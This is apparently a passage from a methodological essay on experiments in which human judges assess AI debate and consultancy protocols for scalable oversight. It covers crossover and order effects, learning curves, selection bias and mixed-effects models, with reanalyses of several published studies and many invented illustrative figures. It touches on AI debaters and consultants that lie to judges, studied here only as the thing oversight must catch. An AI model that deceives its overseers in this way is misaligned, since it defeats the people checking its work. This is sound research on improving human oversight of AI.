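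If judges do 40 cases in one sitting, the total number of cases each judge has done always equals the number done in that sitting. If accuracy fell by half a point per case, from 70% to 50.5%, researchers couldn't tell whether judges learned nothing and lost half a point per case to tiredness, or gained two points per case from practice and lost two and a half to tiredness. More judges wouldn't help, because the two counts would still be equal for every judge.

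With four sittings of ten cases on different days, the count for the sitting returns to zero each time while the total keeps rising.

| Sitting | Accuracy on first case | Accuracy on tenth case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 80% | 75.5% |
| 4 | 85% | 80.5% |

Judges are equally rested at the start of each sitting, so the rise of five points from the first case of one sitting to the first case of the next, or half a point per case, comes from learning. Within a sitting, accuracy falls by half a point per case despite this learning, so tiredness must be lowering it by a full point per case.

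If 30 judges completed this schedule, the 15-point improvement between the first and last sittings would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it would be easy to detect. The effect of tiredness would be harder to detect. Comparing the first five cases of every sitting with the last five, and allowing for learning, would give an estimated loss of five points with a standard error of about 2.6, which is barely distinguishable from no loss. A statistical model that includes each case's position in its sitting can make better use of the same data.

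The method also assumes that rest removes tiredness and that judges remember what they learned from one sitting to the next. Researchers should therefore leave at least a night, but not several weeks, between sittings and hold them at about the same time of day. They should randomise the order of the cases, so that hard ones don't collect at the end, and use each protocol equally often early and late in a sitting.

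## Comparing several protocols with the same judges

If each protocol is used equally often early and late in a sitting, tiredness won't count against one of them. But judges also use what they learn under one protocol when they move to the next. Researchers who give the same people both debates and consultancies, as the two main studies did, have to prevent that learning from affecting the comparison, or at least work out how much it matters.

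### Why researchers reuse judges

Some people are much better at judging than others. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the two best judges were right in all 36 of their debates, while the full panel was right 84% of the time. If judges like these were assigned by chance to a debate-only group, debate would look better than it is. When every judge tries both protocols, a strong judge raises both averages by about the same amount, so the difference between them hardly changes.

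Using the same judges for every protocol makes the results more precise. Suppose 40 judges complete 40 cases each. They average 80% with debate and 72% with consultancy, and their skill varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. If half of them judge only debates and the other half only consultancies, the measured gap has a standard error of about 3.8 points. If all 40 judge 20 debates and 20 consultancies, the standard error falls to about 2.1. Separate groups would need roughly 130 judges in total to reach the same precision. The textbook chapter *Cross-over designs* explains that drug trials can need fewer patients for the same reason, because each patient serves as their own comparison.

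Using the same judges for both protocols helps less if some judges are good at debate and others at consultancy, since their differences then only partly cancel. Judges also need new questions for the second protocol. Researchers should swap the question sets between protocols for half the judges, because otherwise an easy set could favour one protocol.

### Order effects and carryover

An order effect is a change in performance that depends on when judges use a protocol, regardless of which one came before. For example, a judge may do better in the second week because the screen is now familiar. Carryover is a change in performance under one protocol because judges used a particular other protocol first, as when a judge asks a consultant sharper questions after watching debaters rebut each other.

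Drug trials deal with carryover by leaving a gap between treatments, called a washout, while the body clears the first drug. *The controversy over the AB/BA design* (Stephen Senn) concludes that an adequate washout is the only defence. This is a problem for oversight studies, because a break doesn't erase what judges have learned. After a month away, a judge may have forgotten where the confidence slider is but will probably still know that a genuine quotation can mislead. A break long enough to erase that knowledge would also erase the judge's training. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a clever prompt in one session changes how people approach every later problem.

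Carryover is easier to handle when it is the same in both directions, but practice in debate may well help judges more in consultancy than practice in consultancy helps them in debate. A judge who has watched 20 debates has seen opponents supply the next line of a misleading quotation or point to a passage nobody had mentioned. In a consultancy, this judge can ask the consultant what the missing opponent would say. A judge who moves from consultancy to debate gains less from having practised such questions, because a real opponent now raises the objections. McGraw Hill's *Research Methods in Psychology* calls this unequal carryover differential transfer.

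Nobody has measured unequal transfer between these two protocols, and it could also go in the opposite direction. A judge who has learned from debates to believe unanswered claims will trust a liar too much in consultancy, where no opponent answers.

### How an eight-point gap becomes one or twelve

Suppose that debate's true advantage over consultancy among new judges is eight points (80% against 72%). Suppose also that judges improve by four points in their second block of cases, whichever protocol they use. Those who start with debate gain three more points in their later consultancies, because they have learned to imagine the opponent. Starting with consultancy gives no such extra gain in later debates.

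| Design | Debate | Consultancy | Apparent advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes debate first | 80% | 79% | 1 point |
| Everyone takes consultancy first | 84% | 72% | 12 points |
| Half take each order | 82% | 75.5% | 6.5 points |
| Half take each order, counting only first blocks | 80% | 72% | 8 points |

A study with a fixed order could therefore find that debate hardly matters or that it matters enormously, depending on which protocol comes first, even with the same judges and protocols. Balancing the orders removes the general practice gain, because both protocols get the extra four points equally often. It doesn't remove the other three points, which only consultancy gets. They apply to half the judges, so they reduce the gap by 1.5 points.

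Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive the general rule:

balanced estimate = true gap + ½ × (carryover into debate − carryover into consultancy)

Here that gives:

8 + ½ × (0 − 3) = 6.5

Carryover does not bias the balanced estimate if it is equal in both directions. If starting with consultancy also added three points to later debates, the estimate would be exactly eight. Adding more judges would not remove the bias from unequal carryover, since a larger study would only measure the biased estimate of 6.5 more precisely.

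A loss of 1.5 points out of eight is about 19%. Liu and Zhang cite Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler's review of survey experiments, in which measuring the same people repeatedly shrank effects by roughly 20%. Opinion surveys are very different from debates, but the similar figure suggests that the example is not far-fetched.

### Balanced orders and Latin squares

With two protocols, researchers can randomly assign half the judges to each order. When researchers average each judge's gap between the protocols, the practice gain cancels only if the two groups are the same size. If 30 of the 40 judges in the example started with consultancy, this average would be 9.25 points. Liu and Zhang recommend calculating the gap separately in each block and averaging the two results, which gives 6.5 points again.

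Three protocols have six possible orders, which a medium-sized panel can cover. Four have 24, so researchers usually pick a few of them with a Latin square, a grid in which each protocol appears once in every row and once in every column. The simplest kind just moves each row along by one place (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), but then B comes straight after A in three rows out of four, and any carryover from A falls mainly on B. A balanced Latin square avoids this. *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs* gives a recipe that works for any even number of conditions, and for four protocols it produces these orders:

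| Group | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debate | Consultancy | No help | Open chat |
| 2 | Consultancy | Open chat | Debate | No help |
| 3 | Open chat | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
| 4 | No help | Debate | Open chat | Consultancy |

Each protocol immediately follows each of the others exactly once. But two of the four groups judge consultancy after debate, so if what they learned from debate lasts, consultancy still gains 1.5 points on average.

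Khan and colleagues mixed the protocols throughout each judge's work, which spreads practice more evenly than large blocks do. But judges who keep switching soon have experience of both protocols, and they then apply what they learned in debates to nearly every consultancy. With the numbers in the example, the apparent gap would settle at about five points.

### First blocks, and why tests for carryover are weak

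Nothing can carry over into a judge's first block. If the researchers assigned the orders at random, the first blocks alone form an ordinary study with separate groups, and comparing them gives the true gap of eight points on average. But using only the first blocks discards half the verdicts, and differences in skill between judges again add noise to the comparison. With the 40 judges above, the standard error rises from 2.1 points to 4.3.

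In 1965, James Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure for drug trials that uses the data to choose the analysis. Researchers first test for carryover. If they find any, they analyze only the first period. Otherwise they analyze both periods.

Senn (2020) explains in *Testing Times* that the test compares each group's total over the two periods. In the example, judges who start with debate have a total of 159 (80 + 79) and those who start with consultancy have 156 (72 + 84), a difference of three points. But the two totals come from different people, so the test is affected by the differences in skill that researchers reuse judges to avoid. With 40 judges, the difference has a standard error of about 7.6 points, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect this carryover only about 7% of the time.

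To have an 80% chance of detecting the carryover, the researchers would need about 2,000 judges. With that many, they could measure debate's advantage from the first blocks alone, with a standard error of 0.6 points, and would not need to combine the blocks. Liu and Zhang show that, under conditions that usually hold, the test for carryover is less powerful than a test of the treatment itself on first-period data. They also cite a calculation by Brown (1980) in which the carryover test needed ten times as many people.

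The two-stage procedure misleads even when there is no carryover, as Peter Freeman showed in 1989, because researchers who follow it tend to use only the first blocks when chance has made those blocks unreliable. Suppose the stronger judges happen to start with debate. Their totals will be higher, so the test may wrongly report carryover. The researchers will then use only the first blocks, where stronger judges did the debates and weaker ones did the consultancies, and debate's advantage will look too large.

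Liu and Zhang used figures from a survey experiment with 453 people to estimate how often the two-stage procedure's 95% confidence intervals contain the true effect. The intervals contained it 92% of the time when there was no carryover, and as little as 43% of the time when there was some. In *Viewpoint*, Senn complains that researchers were still using the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

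A better question is how much carryover would change the conclusion. In the example, the balanced estimate is 6.5 points with a standard error of 2.1. The result would lose statistical significance if starting with consultancy helped later debates about five points more than starting with debate helped later consultancies. If researchers expect the opposite, they can be fairly confident that debate is better, though not that its advantage is 6.5 points. Liu and Zhang checked eight papers this way. The difference in carryover averaged 35% of the estimated effect, and would have had to reach about 117% to overturn the typical finding.

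Ho and Min suggest another design, in which researchers randomly assign the protocol again for the second block, so that some judges repeat the one they have just used. In the example, judges would score 79% in a second block of consultancy if they had started with debate and 76% if they had started with consultancy. The three-point difference is a direct measure of the unequal transfer, but it again compares different people, so this design also needs a large panel.

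### Whether the first block is the right standard

Psychologists have disagreed about how much to trust studies that test the same people under several conditions. Greenwald (1976) discusses E. C. Poulton's 1973 conclusion that researchers should ordinarily avoid such designs or back them up with separate groups for each condition. Greenwald doubts that separate groups are a neutral standard, because people who see only one condition still bring experience from outside the laboratory, and seeing a single condition is itself a context.

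This objection applies to judges as well, since someone who has never seen a formal debate has still dealt with salespeople and chatbots. The gap is eight points among judges who are new to both protocols and five points in second blocks (84% against 79%). The five-point gap is probably more relevant to an organisation that trains its overseers in both debate and consultancy. For that organisation, what judges learn from debate is a benefit of the training, and a study that removed that learning would overstate how much debate adds.

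### Order in published studies

The study by Michael and colleagues resembles the debate-first design, because they collected data from February to August 2023 but added consultancy only in June. Consultancy may therefore have benefited from the judges' practice at debate and the coaching in their group sessions. If the numbers in the example applied, a fixed debate-first order would understate debate's advantage by seven points, and the true gap would be 17 points, not the ten they observed.

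That figure is only an illustration, since skills specific to debate would bias the result the other way. The panel also changed over the spring and summer as people became available, so some judges had much less practice than others. A comparison limited to sessions from June onwards would be fairer, if it included enough human debates. It would also be imprecise, because the whole study had only 96 human consultancies.

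*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used the opposite order. Its judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true, with help from GPT-4o as either a consultant or a pair of debaters. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy.

The main text reports 68 judges who completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates. According to an appendix, the numbers differ because all 68 judged consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully selected.

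Selection and practice together could account for much of the ten-point gap. If the 17 judges who left had been right in only half their consultancies, the other 51 would have averaged about 63%, and selection alone would explain three points. A practice gain of four points would then leave debate with an advantage of about three. Nobody knows whether the real effects were this large. The researchers could remove the selection effect by comparing the 51 judges' debates with their own earlier consultancies, but practice could still favour debate because it came second.

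Some of the evidence still favours debate. Before receiving any help, judges were right about 63.2% of the claims in the debate phase and 61.4% in the consultancy phase, so the later judges didn't know much more about COVID-19. Debate remains about eight percentage points ahead after subtracting these baselines. But Senn warns in *The AB/BA crossover* that baseline measurements don't remove carryover. Here the baselines measure what judges believed about the claims, but not how well the judges had learned to question an AI.

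Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges, which don't learn from one case to the next unless someone gives them the earlier cases. All of them did better with debate, one by 19 points. This suggests that order and selection don't fully explain debate's advantage, although results from AI judges can't show how large that advantage is for people.

A third study, which tested AI assistance instead of debate, has a similar problem. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to score 12 teaching videos, first alone and then while seeing an AI system's scores and reasons. On the parts of the task where the researchers had not planted errors, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. Dong and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effect of the assistance from the effects of practice, growing familiarity with the scale or seeing the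 same material again.

Balancing the order wouldn't solve this, because experts who have read the AI's comments on a video can't then score it as if they hadn't. The study needed a second group that scored the videos twice without AI. The AI's comments had also influenced the reference scores. When the researchers used references based only on the experts' unaided ratings, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10, so even a small gain in the second group would matter.

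### One case per person

Researchers can avoid all these problems by giving each person a single case, so that no earlier protocol can affect their answer. The study by Carro and colleagues and the detective-story study of misleading rhetoric both used this design.

Giving each person only one case requires few extra verdicts. To measure the eight-point gap with a standard error of 2.1 points, researchers would need about 1,700 people judging one case each, compared with 1,600 verdicts from the panel of 40. But they would have to recruit and prepare all 1,700 people. That is feasible for a 15-minute session but usually not when each person needs an hour of onboarding and several hours of practice, so studies of this kind nearly always describe beginners.

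### Choosing between the same judges and separate groups

Some comparisons clearly need a separate group of judges for each protocol. *The Problem of Carryover Effects* gives the example of a surprise memory test, which is a surprise only the first time someone takes it. Likewise, researchers can test each person only once if they want to know whether people notice that an AI is lying when nobody has warned them. Separate groups are also better when the eventual overseers will be newcomers who use one protocol.

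Otherwise, the choice depends on whether the extra precision is worth the possible bias. As a rule, researchers who want to measure the size of the gap should use the same judges, in balanced orders, if:

(½ × difference in carryover)² + (standard error with the same judges)² < (standard error with separate groups)²

For the 40 judges in the example, the left side is 1.5² + 2.1² = 6.7 and the right side is 3.8² = 14.4. The same-judge design is clearly better, and stays better unless the difference in carryover exceeds about six points. With 400 judges, the standard errors shrink to about 0.7 and 1.2 but the bias stays at 1.5, so separate groups are better. Researchers can't know the carryover in advance, so they should use the largest value they find plausible, perhaps from a pilot or a similar study.

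Reusing judges is easier to justify when the question is only whether one protocol is better. *Using the Maximum Test Statistic in the Two-Period Crossover Clinical Trial* reports a result by Willan and Pater (1986) for carryover that shrinks the measured effect. Analysing both periods is more likely to detect a difference than analysing the first period alone if the carryover, as a share of the true effect, is below:

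2 − √(2 × (1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the correlation between a person's results in the two periods. Even if *r* is zero, the limit is 0.59, well above the example's 0.375 (three points out of eight).

A trained panel will usually be too small to split into separate groups. Researchers should therefore randomise the order of the protocols, make the first blocks as large as possible, and decide before the study whether the balanced estimate or the first-block estimate will be the main result. They should publish both estimates, along with each protocol's accuracy in each order, so readers can see whether the gap between protocols depends on which came first.

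## Finding out whether judges improve with experience

Balancing the order of protocols keeps practice from favouring one of them, but it doesn't measure how much judges learn. Researchers need a learning curve for that, plotting performance against the number of cases a judge has completed. Nobody seems to have published one for people judging debates or consultancies.

### What the two main studies can tell us

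Khan and colleagues came closest to testing whether judges improve, because the same panel judged a series of experiments over about ten weeks. Accuracy on finished debates stayed between 86% and 92%, but this doesn't show whether the judges learned, because the researchers changed something each time. They replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4-Turbo in the second experiment, told the debaters to clash more in the third, and compared arguments of about 100 words with arguments of more than 300 in the fifth. Each experiment also used new questions, sometimes only 16. If half of the 152 verdicts in the second experiment were on debates, its debate accuracy has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, so chance could produce most of the spread.

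These judges also had little room to improve. They had completed 48 training and selection cases before the series began, and even a perfect judge would probably score a few points below 100% because of errors in the answer key. A panel that starts near 90% can learn a good deal without its accuracy changing much.

The main test is better suited to measuring learning. The model and prompts stayed the same for four weeks, each judge received the 47 questions in random order, and no judge found out the answers. Comparing accuracy in the first and second halves of each judge's cases would be a fair way to measure improvement, at least for people who had already completed about 160 cases. Khan and colleagues don't report this comparison, and no one else seems to have made it with their data. Roughly 480 of the verdicts were on debates, enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 84% to 92% but not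 a much smaller one.

Michael and colleagues also released their data, so someone could sort the sessions by case number, but the result would be harder to interpret because the debaters were practising too. If judges got better at catching lies while debaters got better at telling them, accuracy could stay flat.

The paper reports that the better half of the judges were right in at least 90% of human debates. This shows how much judges differed, but not whether any of them improved. Some of the difference was also luck. If 19 people shared the 154 human debates equally, each judged about eight, and a judge whose true accuracy is 84% will get all eight right a quarter of the time.

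One result in that study hints at learning. The researchers asked judges only to work out which answer was correct, partly to see what habits would form. Judges usually decided strongly against a debater who was caught in an obvious lie, without being told to. Michael and colleagues describe this as a norm that formed among the participants, but they don't say when it appeared, so some judges may have judged this way from their first case.

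### Evidence from similar tasks

The best evidence that judges improve comes from fact-checking. In the first wave of the study by Jain and colleagues, 475 people checked AI-written sentences without AI help and were right 75.1% of the time. In a later wave, people from the same recruitment pool were right 82.7% of the time. Both waves used the same 1,918 sentences and collected thousands of ratings, so chance and easier material are unlikely to explain the gain. Memory can't explain much of it either, because someone who rated 42 sentences in the first wave would have seen only about 2% of their later sentences before.

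But the paper doesn't show that the same people took part both times, and weaker raters may have been less likely to return. The later raters also seem to have worked more slowly, completing 13 ratings an hour compared with 25 in the first wave, and spending longer on each sentence could raise accuracy without improving skill. The figure of 13 includes people who had AI assistance to read, so it is unclear how much the unaided raters slowed down.

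Extra motivation is a less likely explanation. In a side experiment, Jain and colleagues offered to double people's hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. On the sentences hardest for the AI, their unaided accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found no improvement. Its 67 participants completed three sessions over four weeks, judging news items alone before discussing them with an AI. Their unaided accuracy was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first (95% confidence interval: 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher). The decline may not be real, but a large improvement is unlikely. Perhaps the fact-checkers improved because many of them had practised doing the research themselves, while these participants could let the AI do it.

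Even a clear improvement can be hard to explain. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026), 59 clinicians and students each held two conversations with AI patients and received feedback on their communication. Their average score rose from 0.403 to 0.471, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to the training. They had no comparison group, and participants may have become used to the interface or learned what the scoring rewarded. The rise of 0.068 was larger than the gap between people with and without earlier communication training (0.468 against 0.426). One conversation is unlikely to have taught them more than a previous course, so at least part of the gain probably came from familiarity with the exercise.

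### Changing one's mind within a case

A judge whose confidence in the correct answer rises from 50% to 80% during a debate has learned something about that question, but won't necessarily do any better on the next one.

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues measured this first kind of change. In one condition, people gave a verdict, read a debate and gave another verdict. They then discussed the question in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, for up to ten minutes. They were right 52.0% of the time before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the discussion. The drop after the discussion amounted to a single verdict, so the discussion added nothing. When the researchers combined people's verdicts by majority vote instead, the groups were right 62.5% of the time.

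In another condition, each person deliberated with two AI models. Accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, but neither change was statistically significant.

Each person judged only one case, so these figures can't show whether judges improve with experience. The study came closest with a condition in which people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. For example, someone might read about US policy on supersonic aircraft and then answer a question about an accident involving one. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first claim and 58.4% on the second, which was not significantly better than guessing. Even if the gain is real, people had learned about the topic, which wouldn't help them judge a debate about something else.

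Researchers can measure both kinds of change by asking judges for a verdict before and after every debate. Suppose that in their first ten debates, judges average 50% accuracy before the debate and 70% after. If those figures are 50% and 80% in their last ten, the judges have become better at using debates. If they are 60% and 80%, each debate still adds 20 points on average, but the judges have become better at guessing the answer beforehand. Rahman and colleagues collected verdicts before and after each case, but their judges averaged fewer than nine debates each, which is too few to plot a learning curve.

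### Three shapes of learning curve

How quickly judges improve determines how much practice is worth paying for. Psychologists often describe practice with one of two smooth curves. Under a power law, errors fall by the same proportion each time the number of cases doubles, so progress slows but never stops. Under an exponential curve, each case closes the same share of the remaining gap between the judge's performance and a final limit. Judges may also improve suddenly, for instance when they realise they should always wait for the rebuttal.

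The table gives an example of each, for judges who start with 30% errors. The formulas for the smooth curves, where *n* is the case number, are:

power law: errors = 30 × *n*^(−0.3)

exponential: errors = 10 + 20 × 0.5^((*n* − 1)/10)

| Case | Accuracy, power law | Accuracy, exponential | Accuracy, sudden insight at case 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 11 | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| 21 | 88% | 85% | 90% |
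| 51 | 91% | 89% | 90% |

If improvement follows the power law, ten practice cases provide most of the benefit, but if it follows the exponential curve, judges need about 40 to get close to their limit. If improvement comes from an insight, explaining that insight during training would be more efficient than waiting for judges to discover it.

Unfortunately, a panel's average can hide which of these is happening. Imagine that every judge is right 70% of the time until the insight comes and 90% of the time afterwards, and that each case has a 5% chance of producing it. After *m* cases, the panel's average accuracy is:

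90 − 20 × 0.95^*m*

The judges' average accuracy follows a perfect exponential curve. After 14 cases it is about 80%, but about half the judges are still at 70% and the rest are already at 90%. A researcher who relied on the average would give everyone more practice, although the judges at 70% need a short explanation instead and the others need no more training.

Averaging exponential learning curves with different rates can also produce something close to a power curve. The psychologists Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort pointed this out in 2000 when they challenged the power law, which many of their colleagues had treated as a general law of practice. They found that exponential curves usually fitted individual people better. Most of that research measured how fast people performed a task, so it may not tell us much about accuracy in debates.

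Plotting each judge separately doesn't solve the problem, because a single judge's verdicts are too noisy. If a judge's accuracy jumps from 70% to 90% after 14 of 50 cases, the measured jump has a standard error of about 13 points. Changes in behaviour are easier to see, so researchers could align the judges' records at the case where each began waiting for rebuttals, then compare accuracy across judges before and after that point. They shouldn't use accuracy to choose the point, because a lucky run of correct verdicts would then look like the result of an insight.

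### Why selected judges seem to get worse

Many studies begin with a pilot and keep the judges who do best. These judges' scores then tend to fall, even if their skill stays the same, because some of them did well in the pilot by luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Take a large group of judges whose true accuracy averages 75%, with a standard deviation of five points. Each judges 20 pilot items, which gives each score a standard error of about 9.7 points. Luck therefore makes the scores differ much more than skill does. The share of the variation that reflects real skill is:

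5² ÷ (5² + 9.7²) = 0.21

| | True accuracy | Pilot score | Score on a second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, whom the researchers keep | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| Bottom half | 73% | 66% | 73% |

The selected judges' scores fall by seven points even though the judges have not become worse. If their ability improved by seven points after the pilot, their scores would stay at 84% and the researchers would conclude that the judges had learned nothing.

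Researchers could make the opposite error with the bottom half. If they gave these judges extra training instead of dismissing them, the judges' scores would rise from 66% to 73% even if the training were useless. Any course for struggling judges will look effective unless researchers compare those who took it with equally weak judges who didn't.

Parrish and colleagues selected judges this way, keeping the more accurate half of their 32 pilot judges. Khan and colleagues selected judges by their agreement with other judges over 24 cases, but later found that accuracy ranked them in much the same order. The 21 who stayed had therefore probably been somewhat lucky too. This luck makes the selection phase a poor starting point for a learning curve, but it doesn't bias the published accuracy in the main test, which used new questions.

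Researchers can avoid this problem by selecting judges on one set of items and measuring their starting level on another. They can also correct individual scores by multiplying each judge's distance from the average by 0.21, the share of the variation in pilot scores that reflects skill. A judge who gets 18 out of 20 in the pilot is 15 points above average. The best guess is that about three of those points reflect skill, which puts the judge's true accuracy at about 78%. The pilot would need about 75 items for even half of the variation between judges to reflect skill.

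Regression to the mean may also have enlarged one result in the study by Carro and colleagues. People in the main debate condition started at 41%, while those in every other condition started between 50% and 52%. If the low start was partly bad luck, some of their 16-point gain could be a return to normal. People in the group discussion condition started at 52% and gained 11 points from reading a debate, which may be a better estimate.

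### How many verdicts it takes

Suppose that practice raises accuracy from 75% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need the following number of independent verdicts at each stage:

7.85 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 250

The 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates, and the terms in brackets measure how much verdicts vary by chance at each level of accuracy. The number needed rises steeply as the improvement gets smaller.

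| True improvement | Verdicts needed at each stage |
|---|---|
| From 75% to 90% | About 100 |
| From 75% to 85% | About 250 |
| From 75% to 80% | About 1,100 |

Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates. Splitting them into an early half and a late half leaves 77 in each, enough to detect a rise in judge accuracy from about 76% to 92%, but not a much smaller one. Judges could therefore have improved by ten percentage points even if a reanalysis found no significant improvement.

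A panel of 25 can provide 250 verdicts per stage if each judge completes ten early cases and ten late ones. Because those verdicts wouldn't be fully independent, researchers should collect more than the formula gives, or use a statistical model that allows for differences between judges and debates. The three curve shapes are even harder to tell apart, since they differ by only two to five points at case 21.

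### Judges who leave

People often drop out of long studies, and those who leave may be the weaker judges. In the misinformation study, 67 of the 105 people recruited completed all three sessions. If a panel with the same skills as in the example above lost its weakest 36%, average accuracy would rise from 75% to 78% even if no one had learned anything. Real dropouts include both strong and weak judges, so the effect would usually be smaller.

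Comparing the early and late scores of those who finished works if people leave because they are busy or bored, but not if they leave because they have seen a bad score. In that case, the people who remain will tend to be those with lucky early scores. If everyone in the bottom 36% after 20 cases gave up, the others would have averaged 81% on those cases but, without any improvement, would score only 76% on the next set. A real improvement of five points would therefore look like no change. This is another reason not to show judges a leaderboard.

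Researchers should report the early scores of judges who dropped out alongside those of judges who stayed. If the two groups scored about the same, dropout probably didn't distort the learning curve much. Researchers can also pay the judges who left to come back for one last session, which would show directly whether they had improved as much as those who stayed.

### A study that could measure learning

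A good study of learning would keep the model fixed, randomise the order of the questions and bring in new judges at intervals. The first two are fairly easy. Researchers can generate all the debates in advance and save the transcripts, so that later updates to the model don't affect them. They can then give each judge a different random selection of stories in a different order, so that judges don't appear to do worse at any stage just because the stories were harder.

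A study needs new judges to join partway through because things other than the judges' experience can change. Researchers might fix a confusing screen, or judges might start sharing tips online. If everyone starts on the same day, researchers can't separate the effects of these changes from learning.

In a hypothetical study with 75 judges, the researchers recruit everyone at once and randomly divide them into three groups of 25, which start two weeks apart. Each judge completes ten cases every two weeks. The accuracy figures are invented.

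| | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Weeks 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75% (cases 1–10) | 81% (cases 11–20) | 85% (cases 21–30) |
| Group B | Waiting | 76% (cases 1–10) | 80% (cases 11–20) |
| Group C | Waiting | Waiting | 75% (cases 1–10) |

In weeks 5 and 6, all three groups judge the same kind of debates under the same conditions, but group A has already judged 20 more cases than group C and scores ten points higher. With 250 verdicts in each cell, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. The three groups also start at nearly the same level (75%, 76% and 75%), which suggests that the task didn't get easier. If group C had started at 83%, most of group A's apparent progress would have come from something other than practice.

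Recruiting everyone at the start should also keep the groups more alike than if group C had signed up the day before, because both groups will then have time to lose people. Some in group C will lose interest while they wait, and some in group A while they work. The groups still won't be identical, because a tedious or discouraging task drives away different people than a long wait does.

The study needs 1,500 verdicts, about as many as Khan and colleagues collected in their main test and their low-skill debater experiment combined. It would measure learning under only one feedback schedule. Researchers could add a transfer test at the end to see how much of the improvement carries over to new material.

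## Modelling judge skill and reporting experience

Researchers learn less from 75 people giving 20 verdicts each than from 1,500 people giving one verdict each. A judge who trusts every long quotation will keep making that mistake, so their twentieth verdict adds less information than a new judge's first. Verdicts on the same question are also correlated, because some questions are hard for everyone.

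If each judge gives *m* verdicts, the variance of the panel's average accuracy is larger than it would be for independent verdicts by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences in judges' skill. Suppose 20 judges each read 50 debates, and their true accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then ρ is 0.1² ÷ (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.0625 and the factor is about 4. The 1,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 250 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.5 points instead of 1.3.

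Treating every verdict as independent can produce false discoveries. If another 20 judges use consultancy and the two protocols are equally good, a test that does this will find a significant difference about a third of the time, instead of the intended 5%. When the same judges use both protocols, the same mistake can hide a real difference, because the test counts differences in skill that would otherwise cancel out.

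### The model behind the 2023 result

Michael and colleagues first compared debate with consultancy as if the sessions were independent. They acknowledged that the sessions weren't, because some questions came from the same story, some were debated more than once, and the mix of judges changed over time. They then checked the result with a mixed-effects logistic model, which allows for differences between judges.

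A logistic model predicts the log-odds of a correct verdict, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), instead of the probability *p*. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50% accuracy, 1 to 73% and 2 to 88%. This scale keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. The model has four terms:

log-odds of a correct verdict = 1.8 + setting + judge + judge in this setting

The first number, 1.8, is the log-odds that a typical judge in a human debate answers correctly, which converts to an accuracy of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.8)) = 86%. The setting term for human consultancy is −0.7 (p = 0.0487), which lowers the log-odds to 1.1, or 75% accuracy. Both terms are fixed effects, meaning they are the same for every judge.

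The third and fourth terms are random effects, which differ from judge to judge. The third is a judge's general skill, and the fourth allows a judge to be good at debate but poor at consultancy. The model estimates how widely judges vary on each. General skill has a variance of 0.2, or a standard deviation of 0.45, so a judge one standard deviation below the typical judge would be right in 79% of human debates, and a judge one standard deviation above would be right in 90%.

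The table converts all the estimates to accuracy. The range combines both kinds of skill and runs from one standard deviation below the typical judge to one above.

| Setting | Setting term | Extra variance in this setting | Typical judge | Range of judges | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0 | 0 | 86% | 79–90% | 84% |
| Human consultancy | −0.7 | 0.3 | 75% | 60–86% | 74% |
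| AI debate | −0.5 | 0.6 | 79% | 60–90% | 78% |
| AI consultancy | 0.0 | 2.8 | 86% | 52–97% | 80% |

The typical judge is equally accurate in AI consultancy and human debate, but average accuracy is lower in AI consultancy. Accuracy varies so much between judges in AI consultancy that weak judges lower the average more than strong judges, who can't exceed 100%, raise it. An organisation that will use its whole panel should therefore look at the average as well as the coefficient, which describes the typical judge.

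The estimates are imprecise. A coefficient of −0.7 with a p-value of 0.0487 has a 95% confidence interval from about −1.4 to just below zero. If a typical judge is right in 86% of debates, that interval puts their accuracy in consultancy between about 60% and just under 86%. The variance of 2.8 is estimated from only 76 sessions, or four per judge if all 19 judges shared them equally.

The model also doesn't account for differences between questions. Michael and colleagues checked separately whether verdicts on the same question or story varied less than verdicts in general, as they would if some questions were much harder than others. They found little sign of this, but the check is weak because they had only about 1.5 human debates per question. They couldn't compare verdicts by question for AI consultancy because they had only one consultancy per question.

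A deeper problem is that the model treats skill as a property of the judge alone. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that differences in how people respond to an algorithm's advice depend partly on the experiment, through factors such as their trust in the algorithm and their workload. The table is consistent with this, since judges on the same panel differed modestly in human debates but enormously in AI consultancies. A judge's estimated skill may therefore not carry over to a study with a different AI model or workload.

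### Adding questions, practice and tiredness

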